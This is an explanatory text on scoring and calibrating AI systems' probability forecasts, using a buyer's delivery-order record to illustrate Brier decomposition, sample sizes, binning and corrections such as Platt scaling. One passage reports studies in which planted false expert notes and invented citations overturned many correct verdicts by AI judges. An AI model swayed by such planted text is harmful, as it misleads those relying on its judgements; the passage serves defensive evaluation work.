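Many forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would come into use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate they had to be. Another was that a central data store with "wide access" would arrive between 1971 and 1991, but "wide access" could mean access for thousands of people or for billions. By contrast, anyone can check the 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000.

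Other forecasts were precise but hard to check because the data were poor. A 1967 forecast predicted that there would be about 232 million Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. Researchers who later checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which covered only people aged 15 and over.

Forecasters also rarely stated a probability, so nobody can tell whether they were calibrated. The forecasts usually had no baseline, such as a simple continuation of the past trend, to show whether they were hard to get right. Incentives were weak too, because most exercises had no plan for checking the results, and even the people who ran the most prominent ones seem not to have checked them.

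Muehlhauser's last two reasons would apply even to properly scored forecasts. Few studies were designed to show which methods made forecasts more accurate, and results for one group of forecasters and questions may not hold for another. The buyer can avoid many of these problems by noting each supplier's past on-time rate as a baseline, setting a date to check the forecasts, and recording how the system produced each figure.

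### Claims that come true early

Suppose that on 1 January a system makes 100 claims, each giving a different event a 60% chance of happening within a year. The system is perfectly calibrated, and 60 of the events happen, spread evenly over the year.

| Time of tally | Settled as true | Settled as false | Share true among settled claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 months | 15 | 0 | 100% |
| After 6 months | 30 | 0 | 100% |
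| After 9 months | 45 | 0 | 100% |
| After 12 months | 60 | 40 | 60% |

A claim of this kind can come true on any day up to the deadline, but it can prove false only at the deadline. Until then, a tally of settled claims contains only successes, which makes the system look far too cautious. Counting the open claims as false would make the same system look far too confident, because its success rate after three months would be 15%.

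Early tallies also distort the Brier score. Each success at 60% scores 0.16, so the system appears to score 0.16 until the year ends, when the failures are counted and its score rises to 0.24. If the system had instead given each claim a 20% chance and 20% had come true, each early success would score 0.64, but the full group would score 0.16. So a user who compares two systems halfway through the year will tend to prefer the one that states higher probabilities, whether or not it is better.

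The bias reverses for claims that something will *not* happen. "This supplier will not miss a delivery this year" can prove false in January but can't come true until the end of December.

In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) simulated a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each of 100,000 events. The forecasts looked too low at every check made before all the deadlines had passed. Lehmann then examined 2,018 settled events from Metaculus, including 35 that had already happened but whose deadlines were still in the future. Including those 35, which were 1.7% of the total, raised the share of events that happened at a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points.

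The remedy is to wait until the date has passed and then score all the claims in the group together, including those that came true early. If an order due by 30 April arrives on 20 March, the buyer logs the arrival but doesn't score the claim until May. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) recommend the same rule for tests that use past events, keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been verified by now. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and 10% in another, had resolved early.

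### Shorter horizons and interim markers

A claim's deadline can be decades away. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published probabilities for Californian earthquakes over the next 30 years, and Lehmann sees no way to score them in that form before 2038. If the agency had given a probability for each year, researchers could already compare the forecasts for past years with the earthquakes that occurred.

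The buyer can get much the same benefit from nested horizons, which means asking about the same event over several periods that start on the same day. Suppose a supplier is building a factory, and the system gives these chances that it will ship its first order:

- within one month: 5%
- within three months: 25%
- within twelve months: 70%

Suppose a system gives a 5% chance of a first shipment within one month, 25% within three months and 70% within twelve. These figures can't fall as the period gets longer, so 25% for three months and 20% for twelve would be inconsistent. Subtracting each figure from the next gives a 20% chance that the first shipment happens in the second or third month and a 45% chance that it happens in the rest of the year. The remaining 30% is the chance that it doesn't happen within the year.

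After a month, the buyer can score all the one-month claims about different suppliers. If 30 out of 100 claims that the system gave a 5% chance have come true, the buyer can distrust its figures without waiting a year. Good results at one month are less informative about the twelve-month figures, because different things can go wrong. Next month's shipment may depend on whether the machines are installed, and next year's on whether the supplier can still borrow money.

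Nested claims are also not independent evidence. If the factory ships in its second week, that one event makes all three claims true. The buyer should keep a separate tally for each horizon and still score each claim only at its own deadline.

Some distant outcomes are so unlikely to happen early that a forecast over a shorter period is of little use. The buyer can instead use interim markers, which are earlier events that make the outcome more or less likely. If the question is whether a supplier will double its capacity within five years, a marker might be whether it gets a building permit within one year.

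The buyer should ask at the start how much the marker matters. Say the system gives a 60% chance of the permit, a 90% chance of doubled capacity if the permit comes, and a 40% chance if it doesn't. Its overall probability for doubled capacity should then be

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%.

After a year, the buyer can score the 60%. If the permit has come, the system's probability for doubled capacity should be near 90% unless there has been other news. But the buyer can't test the 90% or the 40% until the fifth year, and a system could predict permits very well even if its estimates of how often permits lead to factories are wrong.

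Markers can also replace an outcome that is too vague to judge. To forecast whether the United States will decline as a world power, Metaculus' guidelines suggest asking whether it will lose first place in GDP rankings by 2050, whether the dollar will stop being the leading reserve currency, and whether public debt will pass 200% of GDP. Each of these questions has an answer that people can check, though they may still disagree about whether the answers amount to decline.

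### Which claims enter the record

A system can build an impressive record from easy claims. Muehlhauser's example is "in 10 years, world population will be larger than 5 billion". A preference for easy questions can also be harder to spot. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) found that long-range forecasts by Open Philanthropy's staff were about as accurate as their short-range ones. Prieto suggested that staff may have avoided long-range questions that looked too hard.

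Claims that drop out later are just as harmful. Prieto's data included 1,345 forecasts that were ready for scoring. Staff had scored 743 of them, and 382 of those (51%) had come true. The other 602 were either overdue or marked "not assessed". The share of true forecasts among all 1,345 could therefore be anywhere from 28%, if all 602 were false, to 73%, if all were true. The real figure is probably much closer to 51% than to either extreme, but the scored forecasts alone can't show that.

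Writing claims after the event introduces another bias. Paleka and colleagues point out that news reports are more likely to cover things that happened than things that didn't, so questions based on old news are skewed the same way. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Similarly, a buyer who reconstructs past claims from a folder of complaints would end up with far too many about late deliveries.

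The buyer should choose a rule before seeing any figures, such as "every order above £5,000" or "every tenth order", and get a claim for each order that meets it, because choosing cases by outcome changes the base rate. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *HINDCAST*, found that 83% of 3,427 settled yes-or-no questions on the betting site Polymarket had ended in no. Their test set has almost equal numbers of each answer, which is suitable for comparing models, but a system calibrated on it would greatly overestimate how often Polymarket questions end in yes.

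### Advice that changes the outcome

Suppose the system gives order 118 only a 30% chance of arriving on time. The buyer phones the supplier every day, and the order arrives a day early. The log shows an on-time arrival that was forecast at 30%, although the warning may have been correct and useful.

One solution is to ask for two claims, one for each course of action:

- If the buyer does not chase the order, it will arrive by 31 March: 30%.
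- If the buyer chases it by 15 March, it will arrive by 31 March: 75%.

The buyer scores the claim that matches what they did and voids the other. Metaculus treats paired conditional questions in the same way.

This keeps the scoring fair, but if the buyer chases every order with a low figure, the record will never show how often such orders arrive without chasing. The buyer may also chase an order because of a rumour that the system had no access to, so the chased orders may be more likely to be late than their figures suggest. For orders where a delay would do little harm, the buyer can toss a coin to decide whether to chase. Alternatively, the buyer can collect figures for a trial period without looking at them until the orders are due.

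### Keeping the log and judging the claims

The log should show that each claim came before its outcome. Open Philanthropy's form has spaces for the probability, the prediction and the deadline, which should be an actual date rather than "in one year". The buyer should also record any action taken, alongside the details already logged with each figure, such as the model version. The log should time-stamp entries automatically and prevent anyone from overwriting them. If the system revises 80% to 60% a week later, the revision should go on its own line. The score should use the figure the buyer had when making the decision.

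At Open Philanthropy, the person who made a forecast usually also scored it. Prieto warned that people scoring their own forecasts may unknowingly settle ambiguous cases in their favour. A separate judge who does not know the stated probability has less reason to prefer either outcome.

*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found a negligible difference overall between medical trials whose assessors knew which treatment each patient had received and trials whose assessors didn't. When the outcome was a matter of judgement, though, assessors who knew tended to exaggerate the benefit. An arrival time in a warehouse log leaves little to judge, so the buyer needs a blind judge mainly for disputed cases, such as an order that arrives with damaged units.

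If an AI system does the judging, it may need the same protection. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) asked four AI judges, which could inspect files and run code, to decide whether other AI systems had completed their tasks. A false note saying that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct decisions. In a related test with one of the judges, wording that used "definitely" had a larger effect than wording that used "might". The notes contained verdicts, not probabilities, but "95%" beside a claim could influence a judge in a similar way.

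Confident wording alone seems to have less effect on recent models. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had three models choose between a right answer in hesitant language and a wrong one in assertive language. The models chose correctly 92% to 99% of the time. When the wrong answer came with invented academic citations instead, they chose correctly 51% to 79% of the time. The buyer should therefore remove the system's reasons and citations as well as its probability, and give the judge only the event, the measure, the date and the source.

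AI judges can be accurate enough for routine work. In Bosse and colleagues' sample of 100 questions, a human expert found four errors by the AI judges. The hardest questions required searching a database or showing that an obscure event had not happened. On a question about additions to a US sanctions list, for example, a lack of search results did not mean that nothing had been added. An AI judging claims about deliveries should therefore have access to the goods-in log itself and check that the log is complete for the period.

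### Claims with no checkable outcome

Some claims have no outcome that anyone can look up, such as "This supplier's managers are honest." Another is "Switching suppliers was the right decision", because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Without outcomes, nobody can calculate a Brier score or check whether claims of this kind are true 80% of the time when the system states 80% confidence.

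The buyer can sometimes replace such a claim with a narrower one, such as "an outside audit will find no false invoices by 30 June". That claim can be scored, but dishonest managers may pass an audit. Forecasters can also predict an expert's opinion. One Open Philanthropy forecast gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would consider a grantee's work "very good" after two years. A record of such forecasts measures how well the forecaster predicts the expert, but it won't reveal any mistake they share.

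If a claim has to rest on opinion, several judges are better than one. In a study of 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, 15 people rated the reasoning, and their individual ratings were unreliable even after training. *Better Together*, which reports the study, recommends groups of at least three raters. The buyer should keep these verdicts separate from the delivery record, since a panel can agree and still be wrong about whether the managers are honest.

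## Scoring the claims and correcting the stated confidence

Suppose the buyer now has 400 claims that an order would arrive on time, 100 at each of four levels of stated confidence, and every delivery date has passed. The example is imaginary, but the arithmetic works for any record.

| Stated confidence | Claims | Came true | Squared gap between stated confidence and share true | Squared gap between share true and base rate |
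|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 84 | 0.0121 | 0.0361 |
| 80% | 100 | 73 | 0.0049 | 0.0064 |
| 60% | 100 | 58 | 0.0004 | 0.0049 |
| 40% | 100 | 45 | 0.0025 | 0.0400 |
| All | 400 | 260 (65%) | average 0.0050 | average 0.0219 |

To make this calibration table, the buyer groups the claims by stated confidence and counts how many came true at each level. At 95%, five orders should have been late, but 16 were. At 40%, the system was slightly too pessimistic. The share that came true rises with each level, so the stated confidence helps to rank the orders by how likely they are to arrive on time. Its discrimination, measured on pairs of one on-time and one late order, is 68%.

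### The three parts of the Brier score

The Brier score for these 400 claims, the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, is 0.2106. It splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

0.2106 = 0.0050 − 0.0219 + 0.2275

The first two parts are the averages in the last row of the table. When the levels have different numbers of claims, each level counts in proportion to its size. If n claims have stated confidence p and a share f of them come true, and b is the base rate for all N claims, then

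Brier score = (1/N) Σ n(p − f)² − (1/N) Σ n(f − b)² + b(1 − b).

Saying 65% for every order would give a baseline Brier score of 0.2275, called the base-rate uncertainty. This baseline depends on the orders, not on the AI system, so the buyer should not compare raw Brier scores for reliable suppliers with those for unreliable ones.

Discrimination, the improvement in Brier score available from knowing each order's confidence level, is 0.0219. This is about a tenth of the base-rate uncertainty, so the system's figures leave out most of what decides whether an order is late. Correcting the figures can't increase discrimination, but giving the system each supplier's delivery history might.

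Calibration error, 0.0050, is the part that the buyer can remove by changing the numbers. Reading 95% as 84%, 80% as 73% and so on would bring the score for these claims down to 0.2057. That is a small change in the average, but three-fifths of it comes from the 95% level, where the buyer is most likely to skip precautions. (This part uses squared gaps, so it is not on the same scale as calibration errors given in percentage points.)

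A real system can score badly and still be informative, like the second rain forecaster in the ten-day example. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) separates calibration error from discrimination in the scores of several rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, over 86 days in 2016. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs one of the world's leading systems, but its forecasts scored 0.266, worse than the 0.244 for stating the base rate every day. A simple reference forecast based on climate records scored 0.234. Compared with the reference forecast, the European system had higher discrimination (0.044 against 0.032) but a much larger calibration error (0.066 against 0.022). With the calibration error removed, the European system scores 0.200 and the reference forecast 0.212. These corrected scores are somewhat too optimistic,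 because the correction and the score use the same 86 days.

Li and colleagues split the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus in the same way, using Polymarket questions that closed after its training data ended. The calibration error was 0.012 and the base-rate uncertainty 0.215. Subtracting the discrimination of 0.034 from their sum gives a score of 0.193. Perfectly correcting the model's stated confidence would have reduced the score only to 0.181. Access to the news, which the model did not have, would probably have helped more.

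### How many claims are enough

After only 20 claims at 95%, of which 17 came true, the buyer would have had a share of 85%, almost the same as the final 84%, but much weaker evidence that 95% was too high. An exact 95% interval contains every true rate that would give at least a 2.5% chance of a result this extreme in the same direction. The interval for 17 out of 20 runs from 62% to 97%, which includes the stated 95%, while the interval for 84 out of 100 runs from 75% to 91% and excludes it.

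A system that really was right on 95% of such claims would get 17 or fewer out of 20 right about once in 13 tries, and 84 or fewer out of 100 right about once in 27,000 tries.

At the other three levels, even 100 claims are too few to show that the system is miscalibrated. The intervals are 63% to 81% for the 80% claims, 48% to 68% for the 60% claims and 35% to 55% for the 40% claims, and each includes the stated confidence. The buyer has good evidence of overconfidence at 95% but only weak evidence of it at 80%.

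When about 84% of claims come true, estimating that share to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 50 claims, and estimating it to within five points takes roughly 200. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many claims.

Real records rarely have the same number of claims at each confidence level. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, since superseded, to give a confidence from 0 to 100 for their answers to questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common numbers accounted for 78% to 92% of its answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often, and 85% of those answers were right. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions, and 79% of those answers were right. A user of such a model will soon have enough claims to check its most common numbers, but may never have enough to check the others.

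### Claims that share a cause

The interval for 84 out of 100 assumes that the claims are independent. They would not be if the 100 orders came on 20 lorries, five to a lorry. If a lorry broke down, all five of its orders would be late, and the buyer would have learned about one breakdown rather than five separate errors.

Statisticians often express this as an effective number of claims. For n claims in groups of m, where outcomes within a group have correlation r, it is

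n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

If orders on the same lorry always arrive or fail together, r is 1 and the 100 claims count as 20 independent claims. The interval is then the wide one again, which includes 95%. If r is 0.25, they count as 50, and the interval runs from about 71% to 93%, which still excludes 95%.

The buyer usually won't know r, but can find an interval without it by resampling whole lorries. A short program draws 20 lorries at random from the record, allowing repeats, and works out the share of their orders that were on time. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval. The same method works for orders grouped by port, supplier or month, though it needs a fair number of groups.

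Nested claims about one event also form a group. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, scored an AI forecasting system on 200 questions about published data series. Most questions had several deadlines, so the set produced 591 outcomes. For some comparisons, Murphy therefore resampled whole questions, keeping each question's deadlines together.

Adding more models does not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues found that on events after the models' training data ended, the squared errors of two Claude models on the same question had an average correlation of 0.75. If the buyer asks four similar models about the same 100 orders, the 400 answers give far less information than answers about 400 separate orders would.

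### How the choice of bins changes the result

The average calibration error that Turtel and colleagues reported uses the same gaps without squaring them. For the buyer's four levels they are 11, 7, 2 and 5 points, so the average is 6.25 points. This figure depends on how the buyer groups the claims:

| Grouping | Average calibration error |
|---|---|
| Four levels kept separate | 6.25 points |
| 95% with 80%, and 60% with 40% | 5.25 points |
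| All claims together | 3.75 points |

Merging confidence levels lowers the figure because opposite errors cancel. The 60% claims came true slightly less often than stated, and the 40% claims slightly more often. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) also points out this problem.

Very small bins have the opposite effect. Even if exactly 80% of a system's 80% claims come true in the long run, the share in any one batch will vary by chance. The average gap is about three points in batches of 100 claims and about ten points in batches of ten. A perfectly calibrated system with the buyer's four levels and 100 claims at each would also show an average error of about three points, so chance alone could account for roughly half of the buyer's 6.25 points.

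Splitting the Brier score doesn't work if every claim has a different stated probability and forms its own group. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that the calibration part then equals the entire score. The "share true" for a single claim is its outcome, 0 or 1, so even a calibrated 80% claim looks either 20 points too low or 80 points too high.

A small change in the number of bins can also change the curve. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew calibration curves for one of the Niamey forecasts with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and the three curves looked drastically different. One had a sharp spike near 25% because the bin there held very few forecasts.

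If a system uses only a few confidence figures, the buyer can avoid the problem by giving each figure its own row. Otherwise, the buyer should choose the bins before looking at the outcomes, and compare two systems only if they have the same bins and similar numbers of claims.

### Three ways to correct the figures

Each of the usual corrections takes a stated confidence and returns a corrected probability. For the buyer's record they give similar results:

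| Stated confidence | Lookup table | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 84% | 85% | 84% |
| 90% (not in the record) | No entry | 79% | 80%, by interpolation |
| 80% | 73% | 71% | 73% |
| 60% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| 40% | 45% | 46% | 45% |

A lookup table replaces each stated confidence level with the share of past claims at that level that came true. It corrects each level separately, so it can handle any pattern of errors, but the entry for a level with only five past claims is very unreliable.

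Platt scaling fits one smooth curve to the whole record. It usually works with log-odds. The odds of an 80% claim are 80 to 20, or 4, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Log-odds are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it, and they have no upper or lower limit. A straight line in log-odds can therefore never produce a probability below 0% or above 100%:

corrected log-odds = a × stated log-odds + b.

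A standard program for logistic regression finds the a and b that make the recorded outcomes most likely. For the buyer, a is 0.57 and b is 0.08. To correct a stated confidence of 95%, the buyer takes its log-odds, 2.94, multiplies by 0.57 and adds 0.08 to get 1.76. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts log-odds x back to a probability, which here is 85%.

If a is below 1, as here, the correction pulls figures towards 50%, and if a is above 1, it pushes them towards 0% or 100%. A positive b raises every figure, and a negative b lowers every figure.

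A buyer should not borrow these numbers from someone else's system. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried fixing a at about 1.73, a value taken from earlier work on language models that hedged too much. This worsened the Brier score of their forecaster, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The same setting would turn the buyer's 95% into 99.4%, although only 84% of those orders arrived on time.

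Platt scaling also can't use a stated 100% directly, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite. The usual fix is to cap the figure, and *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) caps it at one in a million below 100%. With that cap, the buyer's curve would correct "100%" to more than 99.9%, which nothing in the record supports. If a system often gives 100%, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, a lookup table with a separate entry for 100% is safer.

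Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher stated confidence should never get a lower corrected probability. It starts with the share of claims that came true at each confidence level and merges neighbouring levels whose shares are in the wrong order. If, after 20 claims at each level, 18 of the 80% claims but only 17 of the 95% claims had come true, the method would merge the two levels and correct both to 35 out of 40, or 87.5%. In the buyer's full record the shares already rise in order, so the result is the same as the lookup table.

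Isotonic regression is most useful when a system states many different figures, because it chooses the bins itself. For the European rain forecasts in Niamey, it replaced every forecast from 17% to 38% with 12.5%, and every forecast from 40% to 81% with 48.1%. The method assumes that the true share never falls as stated confidence rises. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that it gives worse results than it could when that assumption is wrong.

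### When a correction overfits

A correction overfits when it copies chance patterns in the record that won't recur. A lookup table can't worsen the Brier score on the claims used to build it, because at each confidence level the observed share gives a smaller average squared gap than any other single figure. The buyer's score was therefore certain to improve, so its fall from 0.2106 to 0.2057 doesn't show that the table will help with the next order.

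If we assume that the shares in the buyer's record are the true long-run rates, we can work out the expected result on later orders. A perfect correction would lower the score by 0.0050. But a lookup table built from n claims at a level will be slightly off by chance, which adds f(1 − f)/n to the expected score at that level, where f is the true rate. Chance errors in Platt scaling have a similar effect. The table gives the approximate net effect of these corrections on later claims.

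| Past claims at each level | Lookup table | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0053 worse | 0.0002 worse |
| 100 | 0.0029 better | 0.0037 better |
| 500 | 0.0046 better | 0.0045 better |

With 20 claims at each level, the buyer would do better to leave the figures unchanged than to use a lookup table. The table becomes the better choice at about 41 claims per level. Platt scaling estimates two numbers instead of four, so it loses about half as much to chance errors, but the true pattern may not fit its curve. Here the curve gives 71% where the true rate is 73%. That error is trivial with 100 claims per level, but with 500 it puts Platt scaling just behind the lookup table.

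Isotonic regression works much like a lookup table, although merging removes some of the worst errors. It is least reliable at the ends of the scale. If a record has only three claims at 99% and all three came true, isotonic regression corrects 99% to 100%, and a later failure gets the maximum penalty of 1. It also improves slowly as claims are added when a system states many different figures. According to Dimitriadis and colleagues, its error then shrinks with the cube root of the number of claims, so halving the error takes eight times as many claims.

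Fitting a separate correction for each supplier makes overfitting more likely. As a compromise, *When Do Language Models Add Value?* fits a and b once to all the cases and once to each group, then takes a weighted average in which the fit for a group of n cases has weight n/(n + 50). A supplier's own fit would get a weight of 17% with ten past claims and 80% with 200. Murphy's version uses the same a for all sources and lets b vary between them, with a penalty that keeps the differences small.

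### Testing on later claims

To find out whether a correction works, the buyer should test it on claims made after those used to fit it. The buyer can fit the correction to claims judged by 30 June and apply it unchanged to claims made from 1 July onwards. Once the later claims have been judged, the buyer compares the Brier scores of the stated and corrected figures on them.

Splitting the record at random is a weaker test. A strike in May may have delayed 30 orders, and a random split would put some of them on each side, so the correction would already reflect the strike when it was tested. Murphy warns of a similar problem in some of his own results. He corrected each forecast with a curve fitted to all the others, but the others could include forecasts on the same question with a different deadline, so the results may be too optimistic. If the buyer has one-month and three-month claims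 about an order, both should go on the same side of the split.

At a single confidence level, changing 95% to 84% lowers the Brier score if the share of later claims that prove correct is closer to 84% than to 95%. With 100 later claims at that level, the correction passes the test if at least 11 orders are late. If the true rate of late orders is still 16%, this will happen about 94% of the time. With 20 later claims, the result would be much less certain, and the buyer should wait for more before drawing a conclusion.

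### Results with language models

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) tested corrections on later questions in this way in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*. They collected yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, mostly about politics and economics, and asked several models for probabilities, including Anthropic's older Claude Sonnet 4. They fitted Platt scaling to 1,917 questions that closed between April and July 2025, and tested it on 1,614 that closed between August 2025 and January 2026. Their version applied the line to the stated probabilities instead of their log-odds.

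| Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts | Average calibration error | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.104 | 0.146 | 72.3% |
| Platt scaling | 0.034 | 0.129 | 72.3% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.038 | 0.129 | 72.4% |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.027 | 0.125 | 74.2% |

Platt scaling cut the average calibration error from 10.4 percentage points to 3.4. It left discrimination unchanged because it corrects the probabilities using a rising curve, so an event with a higher probability than another before the correction still had a higher one afterwards.

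The correction turned useless forecasts into useful ones. Of the test questions, 83% ended in no, so anyone who said 17% every time would have scored about 0.141. Sonnet 4's stated probabilities did worse than that, and the corrected ones did better.

The last row is Dai and colleagues' own method, a small language model with about a billion parameters. It takes the text of the question and the first model's probability as input, and it can change the order because it uses the question's text. It combines several beta distributions, which are curves over the range from 0% to 100%, into a spread of possible probabilities. The average of the spread is the corrected probability, and the width indicates how uncertain that probability is.

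The model can't learn how wide the spread should be from outcomes alone. A narrow spread around 60% and a wide one with the same average both give the event a 60% chance, so a single yes or no fits them equally well. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the model on human forecasts, using the distribution of forecasters' probabilities on Metaculus and the movement of the price over time on Polymarket. Discrimination rose to 73.2% with outcomes alone and to 74.2% with the human forecasts added.

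The method needed 7,824 training questions, many more than the buyer has, and Platt scaling improved the Brier score about four-fifths as much. The average human forecast scored 0.061 on the same questions, so correction closed only a small part of the gap between Sonnet 4 and that average.

A correction helps most when the original figures are badly off. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling lowered the Brier scores of four models without special training by 0.077 to 0.102, but those of three specially trained models by only 0.001 to 0.007. Dai and colleagues found that it raised the average calibration error of one model trained to forecast from 4.6 to 6.1 points. Murphy found no clear overall gain for a forecaster built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A correction can also fail on a new kind of question, as both Platt scaling and isotonic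 regression did when Dai and colleagues tried them on a third forecasting site.

Whether to correct the stated confidence at all matters more than which of the two standard methods to use. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) compared them on mathematical questions, and neither consistently had the lower calibration error. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, the two methods scored 0.0756 and 0.0757 on 4,974 questions when correcting forecasts from an outside source. Platt scaling is the better default for a small record. In *Pinocchio* (2026), a study of a separate model that estimates whether answers are right, fitting Platt scaling to about 100 labelled cases reduced calibration error without changing the ranking.

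### People who correct by experience

Many people who use an AI system never keep a log, but they may still learn that its "95%" is too high. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can make such corrections in their heads. They recruited 200 people online and showed each one 50 short animations of coloured dots. After each animation, an AI system named the colour with the most dots and gave its confidence to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the AI was right, immediately learned the answer, and earned a one-cent bonus if the judgement was correct.

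The AI was right half the time and each colour had the same number of dots, so the only useful clue was the AI's confidence. Li and Steyvers assigned each participant at random to one of four versions. In the standard version, the AI was usually right when its confidence was above 50%. The threshold was 75% in the overconfident version and 25% in the underconfident version. In the reversed version, the AI was usually right when its confidence was low.

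| Version | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to allow for overconfidence about as well as they learned the standard version. Those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. The reversed version was much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers counted participants as non-learners if they were right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials. In the reversed version, 44% were non-learners, compared with under 15% in each of the others.

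To explain the results, Li and Steyvers assumed that people correct the AI's confidence with a straight line in log-odds, the same formula as Platt scaling, and adjust its slope and height after every answer. This model predicted 75% of the participants' judgements. Participants typically began with a positive slope, meaning they expected the AI to be right more often when it was more confident. In the reversed version, the learners ended with a clearly negative slope, while the non-learners ended with one close to zero. The non-learners had stopped relying on the AI's confidence but had not learned to treat high confidence as a sign of a wrong answer.

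Learning was easier in the experiment than it would be for the buyer. Participants found out immediately whether the AI was right, and Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when the answer comes late or never. The buyer waits weeks for each outcome and by then may not remember the system's output.

The AI's confidence was also far more informative than most real confidence figures. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. With the buyer's calibration table, a person could predict only 67.5% of deliveries correctly, barely better than the 65% from always expecting the order on time. A person would learn very little from 50 outcomes with a signal that weak.

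In other ways the task was harder than real work. The dots gave no clue, so participants had no knowledge of their own to check the AI against, whereas the buyer may know that a supplier has just lost its main driver. The experiment also took about nine minutes, so it can't show whether people keep what they learned or how they would do after months of practice. For slow outcomes such as deliveries, a written log is the safer way to learn how to correct the stated confidence, and it would reveal a reversed signal that many people miss.

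## Judging whether a record applies to a new case or a longer horizon

Suppose all 400 of the buyer's scored claims were about deliveries a month ahead and came from one version of one model with one prompt. The buyer now asks whether a supplier will open a new factory within a year, and the system answers 95%. In the record, 84% of the claims at 95% came true. Lowering the new answer to 84% may still be badly wrong, because the subject and the time horizon are both different.

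Before using the record, the buyer should check how well it matches the new claim:

| What should match | How a mismatch arises | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The record covers deliveries, and the new claim is about a factory | Score about 50 claims on the new subject separately |
| Difficulty | The new suppliers are far more punctual than the old ones | Compare the base rates of the two groups |
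| Horizon | The record covers a month, and the new claim covers a year | Keep a separate tally for each horizon |
| Model version | The provider updates the model | Put the same open claims to both versions, then score about 50 of the new version's claims |
| Prompt | A colleague rewrites the question, which can move the figures by several points | Ask about 20 orders with both wordings and compare |
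| Tools and inputs | The system loses web search or gains a file on each supplier | Run the same claims with and without the change |
| Choice of cases | The buyer used to ask about every order and now asks only about worrying ones | Keep asking about a random tenth of all orders |

A sample of 50 claims at one confidence level can detect only large changes in how often such claims come true. If claims made with 95% confidence still come true 84% of the time, about 97% of such samples will contain between 37 and 47 claims that come true. A result outside that range is a good reason to stop using the old correction. But if the true rate has dropped to 70%, the test will detect the drop only about two times in three.

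The buyer can sometimes correct for a difference in base rates. Across the whole record, the odds of an on-time arrival were 65 to 35, or 1.86. Among the claims at 95%, they were 84 to 16, or 5.25, so a stated 95% multiplied the odds by 2.83. If 90% of a new group's orders arrive on time, the starting odds are 9, and multiplying by 2.83 gives about 25, or a probability of 96%. If only 30% arrive on time, the same calculation gives 55%. The correction assumes that the system still gives 95% to the same share of on-time orders and the same share of late orders as before. It also counts the base rate twice if the system's stated confidence already takes the new suppliers' delivery histories into account.

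A new rule for judging claims can also change the base rate. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models how likely each of 675 cancer trials was to be completed. About 75% were completed, and three of the models had better Brier scores than a constant forecast based on earlier trials. Fezzi then kept only the completed trials and those stopped because the treatment showed too little benefit. Of these, 94% were completed, and all four models did worse than the constant forecast.

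A model can also change without the user asking for a new one. Between two of Fezzi's runs in October 2026, Google began serving Gemini 3.6 Flash to anyone who requested Gemini 3.5 Flash. Discrimination on the same trials rose from 82% to 87%, so the new model was probably better, but a correction fitted to the old one might no longer suit it. The user should therefore log the version the provider reports in its reply, as well as the one requested.

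It also helps to know how much a model's answers vary when nothing has changed, because a user who sees a forecast jump after an update might wrongly blame the update. When Fezzi repeated the same question, a typical forecast moved by about two percentage points, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's forecasts jumped between 0% and 100% on 21% of trials.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench is the main public record of AI systems' claims about events that have not happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it and tests systems every two weeks. Each round has 250 market questions, from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and 250 dataset questions, which a program generates from data series such as share prices (Dominus, *The Copier Line*, 2026). Systems make one forecast for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question. The main leaderboard allows systems to search the web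 and combine several models. New systems are added to it only after 50 days, because *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) found that reliable estimates take about that long.

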